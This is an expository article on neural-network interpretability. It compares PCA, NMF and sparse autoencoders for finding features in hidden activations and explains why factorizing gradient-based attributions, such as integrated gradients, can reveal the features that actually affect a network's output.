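# Factorizing attributions rather than activations to find features that matter for a neural network's output

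## Hidden activations and three ways to factorize them

Each hidden layer of a neural network, a stage of computation between the input and the output, contains many units (single neurons or channels). Every unit takes a numerical value on each input, called its activation. Interpretability researchers study activations to work out what a network has learned. They often look for features, the properties or patterns that a network represents or computes with, such as "there is a wheel here" or "the subject of this sentence is plural". One common way to find features is to record activations over many inputs in a table and then factorize it, which means approximating the table by a small or sparse set of recurring patterns. A variant factorizes a table of attributions instead, which estimate how much each activation contributed to the output.

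### The activation table

The table has one row per input and one column per hidden unit, and each cell holds that unit's activation on that input. What counts as an input depends on the network. In a language model, a row usually stands for one token, the word or word fragment that the model reads at one step. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, compute every unit at each position of a coarse grid over the picture. A researcher can give each position its own row or average over the grid to get one row per image, though averaging loses the information about where in the image a pattern occurs.

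Real tables are large. If 16,000 photographs pass through the image classifier ResNet-50, its last hidden layer fills a table of 16,000 rows and 2,048 columns. An invented table with four images and three units is enough to show the methods at work:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant cat | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat close up | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Cat in front of a large car | 2 | 3 | 6 |

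### Units that respond to several things

The obvious way to read such a table is column by column. Unit 1 is active only when the image contains a cat, and unit 3 only when it contains a car. Unit 2 is active on all four images, and no single label fits it.

Real networks often contain units like this, which researchers call polysemantic. *Zoom In*, an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, describes one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images synthesized to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle quality they share. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet-50. One unit was highly active on lipstick and wild boars, and another on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

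Neurons in language models also seem hard to interpret. According to the blog post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, but only 5,203 explanations (under 2 percent) captured more than half of their neuron's variance. A poorly explained neuron may mix several concepts, or it may track a single concept that the explainer fails to recognize. A commenter on the post gives the example of entropy, which would look like a jumble to anyone who had not studied thermodynamics.

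One feature may also spread over many units. *Zoom In* reports that a single unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars from wheels below and windows above. The next layer has no such clean car detector, and the car signal spreads over a number of units that mostly detect dogs.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by assigning them nearly perpendicular directions. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, and the overlaps do little harm if the features seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks but left open how far it carries over to real ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that it is still a hypothesis in large language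 models. A layer could instead hold fewer features than units and store them along directions that do not line up with the units. The number of features affects the choice of method. Some rotation of the table's axes recovers all the features if they are few and perpendicular, but if they outnumber the units, recovering them requires a dictionary with more entries than the table has columns.

Single units can still be useful. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for units that behave alike in independently trained models. A model with ten times as many units had roughly three to five times as many of these shared ones. The shared units became more selective with scale, while the growing remainder stayed mixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that single units are useful in *Language Model Circuits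 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 hidden units accounted almost entirely for the choice between singular and plural verbs. The same task required about as many entries from a learned sparse dictionary. Arora and colleagues read the units where a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives the individual axes some meaning. When they used the output of the same block, after a further matrix had mixed the units together, they needed about a hundred times as many. Their result shows how few units one behaviour requires, but a unit among those 200 may still respond to something unrelated on other text.

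### One objective, three sets of constraints

A factorization describes each row of an n × p table A as a combination of shared patterns. It approximates A as SC, where the matrix C contains k components, each a pattern over the p units, and the matrix S records how strongly each component is present in each row. The usual measure of error is ‖A − SC‖², the squared difference between the table and its approximation, summed over all cells.

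*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main methods for extracting features from image networks all minimize this error but place different constraints on S and C. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) sets out the same scheme and labels each method. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the components to be perpendicular, non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either matrix, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a small network to compute S from A, with few non-zero entries in each row of S.

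### Principal component analysis

PCA first subtracts each column's mean. The first component is the direction, a list of p weights whose squares sum to one, along which the rows vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The solution is exact. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the table of how each pair of columns varies together, and each eigenvalue equals the variance along its component (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). The first k components also approximate the centred table with the smallest squared error possible for any k components.

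On the cat and car table, the first component is (−0.27, 0.18, 0.95) and accounts for 77 percent of the variance. The second, (0.86, 0.48, 0.16), accounts for the rest. Together with the column means, they reproduce the table perfectly, but neither is a cat pattern or a car pattern. The first is a contrast that rises with unit 3, falls with unit 1, and places the two cat-only images at one end and the image with both objects at the other. This is typical of PCA, because its constraints allow one component to cancel part of another.

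Because PCA ranks components by variance, its leading components may leave out a pattern that is equally strong in every row. Fel and colleagues observe that this can happen to the dog's head when every photograph shows one. PCA is also sensitive to scale. Multiplying one column by ten increases its variance a hundredfold and pulls the first component towards that unit. Dividing every column by its standard deviation removes this effect, but gives a nearly inactive unit as much weight as a highly active one.

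### Non-negative matrix factorization

NMF applies most naturally to tables without negative entries. Many networks supply them, because a common nonlinearity, the ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero. With two components, NMF splits the small table exactly. Component 1 is (2, 1, 0) and component 2 is (0, 1, 3), and their strengths are:

| Image | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
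| Distant cat | 1 | 0 |
| Cat close up | 2 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Cat in front of a large car | 1 | 2 |

The last image's activations are 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 3, 6), which is its row in the original table. A component is a recurring profile of activity across units, and its strength is how much of that profile an input contains. The factorization splits the ambiguous unit 2's activation of 3 on the last image into 1 from the cat component and 2 from the car component.

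To find such numbers, a program starts from a guess and alternates between improving the strengths with the components fixed and improving the components with the strengths fixed. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014) describes a popular rule for each step. To update the strengths, the rule multiplies each one by the actual row's dot product with the component, divided by the current reconstruction's dot product with the same component. These ratios are positive, so the updates never make a number negative. For example, suppose the two components are already right and the guess for the last image is (1, 1). The actual row's dot products with the components are 7 and 21, while those of the reconstruction, (2, 2, 3), are 6 and 11. The strengths become 7/6 ≈ 1.17 and 21/11 ≈ 1.91, then 1.05 and 1.98 after another round, and they approach 1 and 2.

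Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so no component can subtract what another has added. If a component includes something absent from the input, using it adds an error that the other components can't remove. This pushes NMF towards small parts that many inputs share. Gillis gives the example of 2,429 photographs of faces, which NMF with 49 components breaks into parts such as eyes, noses, moustaches and lips.

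NMF lacks PCA's guarantees. Finding the best factorization is computationally intractable in general, so programs stop at a solution that small changes cannot improve, and the researcher has to choose k. The solution also may not be unique. In the cat and car example, each component has one unit and one image to itself, and no other pair of components fits exactly, apart from rescaling. But Gillis gives a table with more than one exact solution, whose rows are (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). One solution uses the first three rows as components, so each feature is spread over two units, and builds the fourth row from half of each. Another uses the three single units as components, so each feature is confined to one unit.

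Fel and colleagues compared PCA and NMF on three image classifiers, using ten object classes with 16,000 images each. On ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA and 0.57 for NMF, so the sign constraint increased the error only slightly. With NMF, 44 percent of the strengths were zero, compared with none for PCA. The NMF components also changed less when the researchers repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images, with an instability score of 0.14, compared with 0.38 for PCA.

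Many language models use nonlinearities that let some activations fall below zero, so plain NMF can't be used on them. A relaxed version, semi-NMF, keeps the strengths non-negative but allows negative entries in the components. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applied semi-NMF with 100 to 400 components to three language models, and kept each component sparse by zeroing all but its largest entries.

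### Sparse autoencoders

PCA can have no more components than the table has columns, and researchers normally run NMF with far fewer. A sparse autoencoder usually has many more, and is then said to be overcomplete. Its components form a dictionary, whose entries are called latents. The network has two parts. An encoder multiplies a row x of activations by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a ReLU, which yields the strengths f. A decoder adds up the dictionary entries in proportion to f to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both parts to minimize, on average over the rows,

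‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The second term penalizes the total strength of the active latents, with weight λ. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number stays constant under almost every small adjustment, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Dictionary entries usually have a fixed length of one. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every entry to match.

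The penalty favours describing each input with few latents, even if that requires a bigger dictionary. For the last image, (2, 3, 6), the cat and car components, rescaled to length one, have strengths of 2.24 and 6.32, which total 8.56. A dictionary entry pointing along (2, 3, 6) would reproduce the row alone at a strength of 7. The objective therefore favours a separate latent for "cat with large car" if the dictionary has room for one, whereas two-component NMF would build the image from the cat and car components.

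Researchers choose λ, which sets the balance between sparsity and accuracy. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) lists results for a dictionary of 131,072 latents on a small language model. Raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active latents from about 100 to 20 and increased the normalized error from 3 to 13 percent. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, also stress that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or starting values can lead to very different dictionaries that reconstruct the activations about equally well.

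All three methods minimize the error in reproducing the activation table. PCA also requires perpendicular components, NMF requires nonnegative components and strengths, and the autoencoder adds a sparsity penalty on the strengths. None of these objectives includes the network's output. Anthropic's researchers wrote of sparse dictionaries that "ordinary dictionary learning only considers activations", and the same is true of PCA and NMF.

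## Why a feature that explains activations may not affect the output

A factorization that ignores the output can give nearly all its weight to activity that has no effect on it. Suppose a hidden layer has two units, and the output is 4 times unit 2. Unit 1 has no influence on anything. Four inputs give these values:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 4 |
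| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Unit 1 has a variance of 25, unit 2 has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. PCA therefore returns the two units as its components, with unit 1 accounting for 99 percent (25/25.25) of the variance. Keeping only that component replaces unit 2 with its mean of 0.5 on all four inputs. This loses 1 percent of the variance, but the reconstructed activations give an output of 2 on every input. Keeping only the other component would lose 99 percent of the variance but reproduce every output exactly.

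The other two methods have the same weakness. With one component, NMF finds a pattern close to (1, 0.05), and its reconstruction gives outputs of about 2, 2, 0 and 0 instead of 0, 4, 0 and 4. For a sparse autoencoder with a penalty of λ = 2 or more, the loss on input D is lowest when no latents are active, because activating one would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the error. Dividing each column by its standard deviation doesn't solve the problem either, because both units would then have the same variance and PCA would not rank one above the other.

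### Features of the data and features of the network

In a 2025 forum post, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued that this problem affects any method that factorizes one layer's activations in isolation. Such methods look for features of the data, which are patterns that describe the activations compactly, but understanding a network requires the network's own features, which are the patterns its later computations use. With a good set of these, a diagram of how features in one layer affect features in the next would have few arrows.

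Text and photographs reflect more regularities in the world than a network of limited size can learn to use. Hidden activations are transformed inputs, so they may contain the unused regularities too. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve, but it processes them as if they were unrelated. The curve will still appear in the activations, and a good factorization will find it. Comparing several layers would not solve this problem by itself because, as one commenter noted, a later layer that only rotates the plane preserves the curve.

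The authors then argue that one layer's activations can't show how the network divides up the structure it does use. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four latents can give each combination its own latent, so that only one is active at a time. With separate latents for colour and shape, two would be active at a time. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined latents, just as it favoured a single latent for "cat with large car". But the activations would be the same if later layers responded to red squares as a single feature, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the activations alone. The authors grant that autoencoders sometimes learn the separate features, when those give the sparser description. They argue only that the sparsest description may not be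 the one the network uses.

The same difficulty arises in deciding how finely features should divide the activations. If the activations lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space, an autoencoder might cover it with 500 latents, each active on a short segment. The network might instead use 100 directions that approximate most of the curve coarsely and a few crucial stretches very finely. Only the later layers determine which stretches are crucial.

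The last premise is that some variation in activations is a by-product of computation. For example, ten units in a layer might jointly approximate x² for an input x. The next layer uses a single weighted sum of the ten activations, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional space matters. The activations also vary along other directions, and PCA or an autoencoder will probably return directions that describe this variation instead of the one that gives x². A researcher could read the right direction off the output weights in such a small network, but this is harder in a realistic one, where a layer might perform 80,000 such computations on overlapping sets of its 40,000 units, with many more layers before the output. One commenter pointed out that in the x² example, the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each activation changes slightly, always lies along the direction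 that gives x².

From these premises, the authors conclude that researchers need information about how the network uses its activations before choosing features, not only afterwards. They do not regard this as proof that activation-only methods must fail. They also doubt that existing alternatives, including sparse dictionaries trained on attributions, can handle all of their counterexamples.

### What an intervention can settle

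Several commenters replied that researchers can test a feature after finding it, by ablating it (removing it from the activations) or steering with it (adding its direction to them) and measuring how the output changes. This works well in the two-unit example, where setting unit 1 to zero leaves every output unchanged. It works less well for red squares, because ablating a "red square" latent may change the output even if later layers use only the colour, not the combination. The authors similarly objected that a direction close to one of the network's own features would also have an effect, so an effect doesn't show that the researcher has found the right direction.

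Another commenter argued that it is useful to know the activations represent human-readable features such as "red" and "square", even if the network divides things differently. The commenter added that the influence of "red" on a later feature should equal the combined influence of "red square" and "red circle", since these cover every red object in the example. The authors answered that the same argument would justify interpreting single units, which represent the activations with no error. They think the whole purpose of a factorization is to work out which combinations the network uses.

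The commenter's argument is strong when a researcher only wants to know whether a concept is present in the activations. But the network may not use that information, so being able to read a feature from the activations is not enough to predict what will happen if someone changes it.

### Tests that rescale or remove latents

In *How Strongly do Dictionary Learning Features Influence Model Behavior?* (April 2024), Lindsey at Anthropic tested the influence of latents. Lindsey trained an autoencoder on activations from a four-layer language model with the standard transformer design. The activations came from the residual stream just after the third layer. The residual stream is a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. For each latent, Lindsey took a sample of inputs on which it was active, multiplied its strength by 0 or by 2, and passed the altered activations through the rest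 of the model. Lindsey then recorded the average rise in the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

Perturbations of the same size can raise the loss by very different amounts, so the choice of control matters. Lindsey compared the effect of rescaling latents with that of random perturbations of equal size, but considered this a weak test. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and latents trained to reconstruct them probably lie in the directions with the most variation. Lindsey also used a stronger baseline that addressed this concern. He concluded that the latents influenced the loss significantly more than chance would predict, but described the results as preliminary.

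If a latent has a strength of 3, ablating it (setting it to 0) and doubling it (setting it to 6) move the activations equally far in opposite directions. Lee and Heimersheim point out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) that ablation nevertheless had a much larger effect than doubling in Anthropic's test. They found that perturbations generally do more damage when they subtract part of the original activation. Some of the effect of ablation may therefore come from removing information rather than from any special sensitivity to the latent's direction.

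Lee and Heimersheim tested directions without this complication. They moved activations in the middle of GPT-2 small along the directions of inactive latents and measured the change in next-token probabilities over about 2 million tokens. Latents from every autoencoder had more effect than uniformly random directions. Against a stricter control, the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, latents had more or less effect depending on the type of autoencoder and its sparsity. Latents from sparser autoencoders had more effect, but a longer forum version, *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2* (Daniel, 2024), notes that they may simply lie closer to the directions of greatest variance.

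The tougher control had more effect than uniformly random directions, so variance and influence tend to go together in GPT-2 small. The two-unit example shows that they can be completely unrelated, but not that they usually are in a real network.

The number of latents that affect the output seems to vary greatly between networks and dictionaries. In models trained on formal languages (artificial languages with explicit grammars), *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found that most latents had no causal effect on the computation. By contrast, the GDM Mech Interp Team at Google DeepMind took its steering results on GPT-2 XL as evidence that latents can be causally meaningful variables, not just clusters in the data. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), which covers six language models and three families of autoencoders, found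 that ablating a latent tied to a single token lowered the model's score for that token. However, the latent for a given token could matter in one family and be redundant in another, so a latent's measured importance depends partly on the dictionary that contains it.

### An audit with known features

In a small artificial network, researchers can check latents against features that are known in advance. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a network to compress 32 sparse inputs into 8 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The network kept 22 of the inputs and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained two autoencoders with 128 latents each on the hidden activations, allowing 4 active latents per input in one and 13 in the other. The denser autoencoder had about 3 percent of the sparser one's reconstruction error, but its latents matched far fewer of the true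 features.

For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent whose direction was most similar to the feature's, then ablated that latent while presenting only that feature. In the sparser autoencoder, the median ablation changed the feature's own output about 169 times as much as it changed the average other output. But ablation had no effect for 2 of the 22 matched latents in the sparser autoencoder and 17 of the 22 in the denser one.

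Most of the 17 latents must have been poor matches from the start, because only about a tenth of the features in the denser autoencoder passed a standard similarity test. The test requires a cosine of at least 0.90 with the true direction (1 means perfect alignment). Bal's abstract, however, describes these latents as having passed it. When Bal retrained the models under stricter controls, 18 of the 22 features passed in the denser autoencoder, and 3 of those had inert latents. In the sparser autoencoder, all 22 passed and 2 had inert latents.

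This audit also uses "inert" narrowly, to mean that the latent never became active when its feature was present, so there was nothing to ablate. In the retrained models, this happened because the network had stored two features in opposite directions along one axis. The autoencoder learned a single latent for the axis, and because a latent's strength can't be negative, it was active for only one of the two features. Steering in the reverse direction still strongly raised the other feature's output, so the direction did affect the output. A close match in direction therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent detects the feature. The results are weaker evidence about unused structure, because this network's task was to reproduce its inputs, so every feature it kept mattered to the output.

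Bal also checked a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small against 83 concepts, each defined by eight sentences about it and eight about something else. Only 7 concepts had a latent that met a looser similarity threshold, a cosine of at least 0.5, and 1 of those 7 latents never became active. The median ablation affected words related to the concept only 1.6 times as much as words related to other concepts. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 5.3, so the results for these seven latents do not establish that ablation had a specific effect.

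### Predicting effects from the weights

To ablate a latent, a researcher must first find inputs that activate it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead predicted a latent's effects from the weights alone. An active latent adds its dictionary entry to the residual stream. At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the dictionary entry by this matrix estimates which tokens the latent makes more likely. This estimate ignores the layers in between.

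Liu and Deng flagged a latent if its top ten tokens were similar both in spelling and in how the model represents them, and if its scores were concentrated on few tokens. On average across layers, they flagged about a quarter of latents in two Gemma 2 models and about a fifth in Llama 3.1 8B. These shares depend heavily on the thresholds. For the larger Gemma model, the share ranged from 50 percent with the loosest to 10 percent with the strictest.

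Whether a latent passed also depended on its layer. In Llama, almost none passed in the early layers, but more than half did in the last. Liu and Deng found the reverse when they compared the encoder's weights with the model's representation of input tokens. Early latents mostly detected input tokens, while late ones promoted output tokens. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) also separates latents that capture patterns in the input from those that mainly influence the generated tokens, and argues that choosing latents poorly can make steering less effective.

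To test their predictions, Liu and Deng ablated flagged latents in eight layers each of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, at the positions where they were most active. The median change in the predicted token's logit was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for unflagged latents active at the same position. The flagged latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. Ablating flagged latents also changed the probabilities over the whole vocabulary much more.

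The comparison may exaggerate the difference. Liu and Deng matched each pair of latents on the length of their dictionary entries, but not on how strongly the latents were active. Ablating a latent removes its dictionary entry multiplied by its activation strength. The flagged latents were at their peak, so ablating them probably removed more from the activations.

Latents without a clear set of output tokens can still affect the computation. Transformers move information between positions in a text through attention, which assigns a weight to each earlier position. Liu and Deng used the next layer's attention weights to predict which latents would change this pattern. Some latents affect which earlier positions a position attends to, and ablating them changed attention a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating control latents did. Others affect how much attention a position receives,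 with a ratio of 9 to 37. In most layers of the Gemma models, latents that failed the token test also had stronger links to attention than those that passed. A researcher who measures only a latent's effect on its top token could therefore wrongly conclude that the network does not use a latent that redirects attention.

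## Computing an attribution for each hidden unit

Ablating every unit on every input would show which activations matter, but each ablation needs its own run of the network. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) wanted to find the least useful channels of the image classifier VGG-16. Testing them all would have taken 4,224 passes over the training data, one for each channel, so they used gradients to make an estimate that takes less computation. A single backward pass, the computation also used in training, gives the gradient of one output number with respect to every activation in a layer. Combining these gradients with the activations gives an attribution table with the same rows and columns as the activation table.

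### Gradient times activation

Let a₁, …, aₚ be a layer's activations on one input, and let F(a) be the target, the output number that the rest of the network computes from them. The simplest attribution for unit j is

aⱼ × ∂F/∂aⱼ

Multiplying a hidden unit's activation by the target's gradient with respect to it estimates how much the target would fall if the activation dropped to zero, assuming the gradient stays the same all the way down. For a linear model, this product is a coefficient times a value, which practitioners regularly inspect when debugging. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) therefore calls it a reasonable starting point for deep networks.

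In the two-unit example, the output is 4 times unit 2, so the gradient is (0, 4) on every input. The attributions are:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Unit 1 was highly active on inputs A and B, but its column now contains only zeros. PCA assigns all the variance to unit 2, and NMF with one component fits the table exactly.

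In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) compared several importance scores with ablation on 100 photographs. For each photograph, they ablated the ten channels of an Inception network that an importance score ranked highest, one at a time, and measured the drop in the predicted class's score. Activation alone was almost unrelated to this drop, with a correlation of 0.07, while gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.92. They warn that the comparison favours the gradient, because removing one channel at a time is much like taking a large step along it.

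Gradient times activation can be inaccurate because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1.1 and the target is max(a − 1, 0). The target is 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the unit's attribution is 1.1. The attribution can also be too small, because the gradient is zero where the target has levelled off. Interactions between units also cause double counting. If the target is a₁ × a₂ and the activations are 2 and 3, each unit gets an attribution of 6, for a total of 12, although the target is 6.

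### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced for a network's inputs, correct these errors by averaging the gradient over a path. The path starts at a baseline a′, often all zeros, and runs in a straight line to the actual activations a. The attribution for unit j is

IGⱼ = (aⱼ − a′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aⱼ (a′ + α(a − a′)) dα

In the product example with a baseline of zero, the point a fraction α of the way along the path is (2α, 3α), and the gradient there is (3α, 2α). The gradient averages (1.5, 1) over the path, so the attributions are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3, which add up to the target of 6.

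This property, completeness, holds in general. Let g(α) = F(a′ + α(a − a′)) be the target's value at each point of the path. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σⱼ (aⱼ − a′ⱼ) × ∂F/∂aⱼ (a′ + α(a − a′))

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(a) − F(a′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the attributions. Therefore

Σⱼ IGⱼ = F(a) − F(a′)

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, but the result still holds because F is continuous and a typical path crosses only a finite number of these points.

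The same proof works for a curved path if the unit's rate of change along the path replaces aⱼ − a′ⱼ. Completeness therefore fixes the total but not how it is divided among the units. For example, suppose the target is the smaller of two activations, 1 and 3. The straight path attributes the whole output to the first unit, because that unit's activation is smaller all along the path. Raising one unit at a time and averaging over both orders attributes half to each unit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They justify the straight path by proving that no other single path always treats interchangeable units alike.

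A commenter on Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a forum post that defends integrated gradients for hidden layers, doubted that attributions need to add up to anything, as completeness requires. The commenter also saw no reason to care about the gradient near the baseline, far from the activations that actually occurred. Someone replied that attributions without some fixed total are hard to regard as attributions. For factorization, completeness has the practical benefit of putting every row in the target's units.

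A program approximates the integral with an average over m points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 percent of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is inaccurate. In the product example, averaging over α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 gives attributions of 3.3 each, so the total is 10 percent too high.

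The extra accuracy of integrated gradients takes more computing time. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) computed attributions for 16 layers of ResNet-50 on 50,000 images. This took 4.1 hours using integrated gradients with ten points, compared with 1.3 hours using a version of gradient times activation. On the language model Gemma-3n, a text of 128 tokens took about 8 seconds with integrated gradients and 0.7 seconds without.

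The two methods agree whenever the gradient is constant along the path. This happens, for example, in a stack of ReLU layers with no added constants and a baseline of zero, because doubling all the activations then doubles the target. How much the methods differ elsewhere depends on the network. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, removed image patches in order of their attribution and measured how quickly the class score fell, where lower numbers are better. Integrated gradients scored 6.18 on one version of VGG-16, against 7.08 for the gradient multiplied by the input. On another version, the two were nearly equal, at 6.23 and 6.24. Two methods that do not rely on plain gradients did better on every network. The test used input patches, so it is only indirect evidence about hidden units.

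### A straight path in the input or in the hidden layer

A researcher can also move in a straight line from one input to another, such as from a black image to a photograph, and track the hidden activations along the way. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the resulting attribution "conductance". *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that summing conductance over all the input features gives integrated gradients along a curved path through the hidden layer, which takes about as much computation as ordinary integrated gradients.

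Every point on the curved path is a set of activations that some input produces, though that input may be an unnaturally dim photograph. A straight line through the hidden layer may pass through activations that no input can produce. However, a unit's activation can rise and fall again along the curved path, so a unit that is inactive at both ends may still receive a non-zero attribution. On the straight hidden path, such a unit always gets zero.

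In the ablation comparison, conductance had a correlation of 0.79, below the 0.92 for gradient times activation. It did better when Dhamdhere and colleagues used each score to choose channels for new classifiers that distinguished five kinds of object. With five channels, average accuracy over four such tasks was 69 percent for conductance, 57 percent for gradient times activation and 47 percent for activation alone. With 20 channels, the gap was smaller, with conductance at 88 percent and gradient times activation at 84 percent.

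### The baseline

By completeness, the attributions sum to the difference between F(a) and F(a′), so the choice of baseline a′ affects what they explain. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a target near zero, such as a black image. A near-zero target isn't enough on its own, because an imperceptibly altered photograph could also score zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then partly reflect the alteration. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects the choice of baseline to what it means for a feature to be missing.

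Zero has a natural meaning for hidden units that follow a ReLU, because it is the value of an inactive unit, but in a residual stream a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the model produces. The average activation over a dataset is an alternative, but feeding one layer's average into the next does not generally produce the next layer's average. Apollo Research concluded that it had no principled way to choose.

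In the two-unit example, using the mean activations (5, 0.5) as the baseline changes unit 2's attributions to −2, 2, −2 and 2, which are the differences between each output and the average output of 2. PCA still gives the same components because it subtracts column means anyway, but NMF can't be used because some attributions are negative. When the gradient varies between inputs, changing the baseline usually changes the PCA components too.

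### The target

A gradient requires a single target, but a classifier may have 1,000 outputs. Computing attributions for every output would add a third dimension to the table. Melander and colleagues avoided this by using one target per input, the score of the class the network ranked highest.

Some networks already produce a suitable number. A network that learns to play a game often outputs a value estimate, its prediction of future reward. The estimate has the same meaning on every input, so a positive attribution always means that a unit raised the predicted reward.

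Class scores are harder to interpret. Researchers often use the score before the softmax, the step that converts scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a unit that does this can have a large attribution without affecting the prediction. Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest removes this shared amount. Melander and colleagues used this difference on ResNet-50 and found attributions about as sparse as those for the top score alone.

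Another possible target is the entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how uncertain the network is. A positive attribution then means that a unit made the network less certain, but it does not show which answer the unit favoured. The gradient of entropy is also zero when all answers are equally likely, and it approaches zero as the probability of one answer approaches 1. Gradient times activation therefore gives very small attributions to the units that produced a confident prediction.

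For language models, a common target is the loss on the true next token, which is the negative log of the probability the model gave that token. This target covers everything the model has learned to predict and doesn't require choosing a class. However, a positive attribution now means that the unit made the prediction worse, and the same unit in the same context can have a positive or negative attribution depending on which token came next.

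### Why signed loss attributions cancel

If the next token comes from the model's own distribution, these signs cancel exactly on average. Let p(t) be the probability of token t given the text so far. The average gradient of log p(t) with respect to activation aⱼ is

Σₜ p(t) × ∂log p(t)/∂aⱼ = Σₜ ∂p(t)/∂aⱼ = ∂(Σₜ p(t))/∂aⱼ = 0

The first step holds because the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the same result for the parameters of any probability distribution. Since aⱼ depends only on the text so far, multiplying the gradient by aⱼ leaves the average at zero.

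For example, suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" a probability of 0.2, and a unit with an activation of 1 raises the score of "is" relative to "are" at a rate of 1. The unit's attribution to the log-probability is 0.2 when "is" comes next and −0.8 when "are" does. The average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, even though the unit affects the prediction. The average square is 0.16 and the average absolute value is 0.32, so either would detect the unit.

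Training produces a similar cancellation on real text, even though real text does not come from the model's distribution. Multiplying a unit's activation by a constant has the same effect on the network as multiplying all its outgoing weights by that constant. Once training has found weights that no small change can improve, this rescaling can't reduce the average loss either, so the average of aⱼ × ∂F/∂aⱼ over the training data must be zero. Molchanov and colleagues observed that the average tends to zero after enough training while the variance does not, and they ranked channels by absolute value, which also gave better accuracy after deletion than ranking by the signed change in loss.

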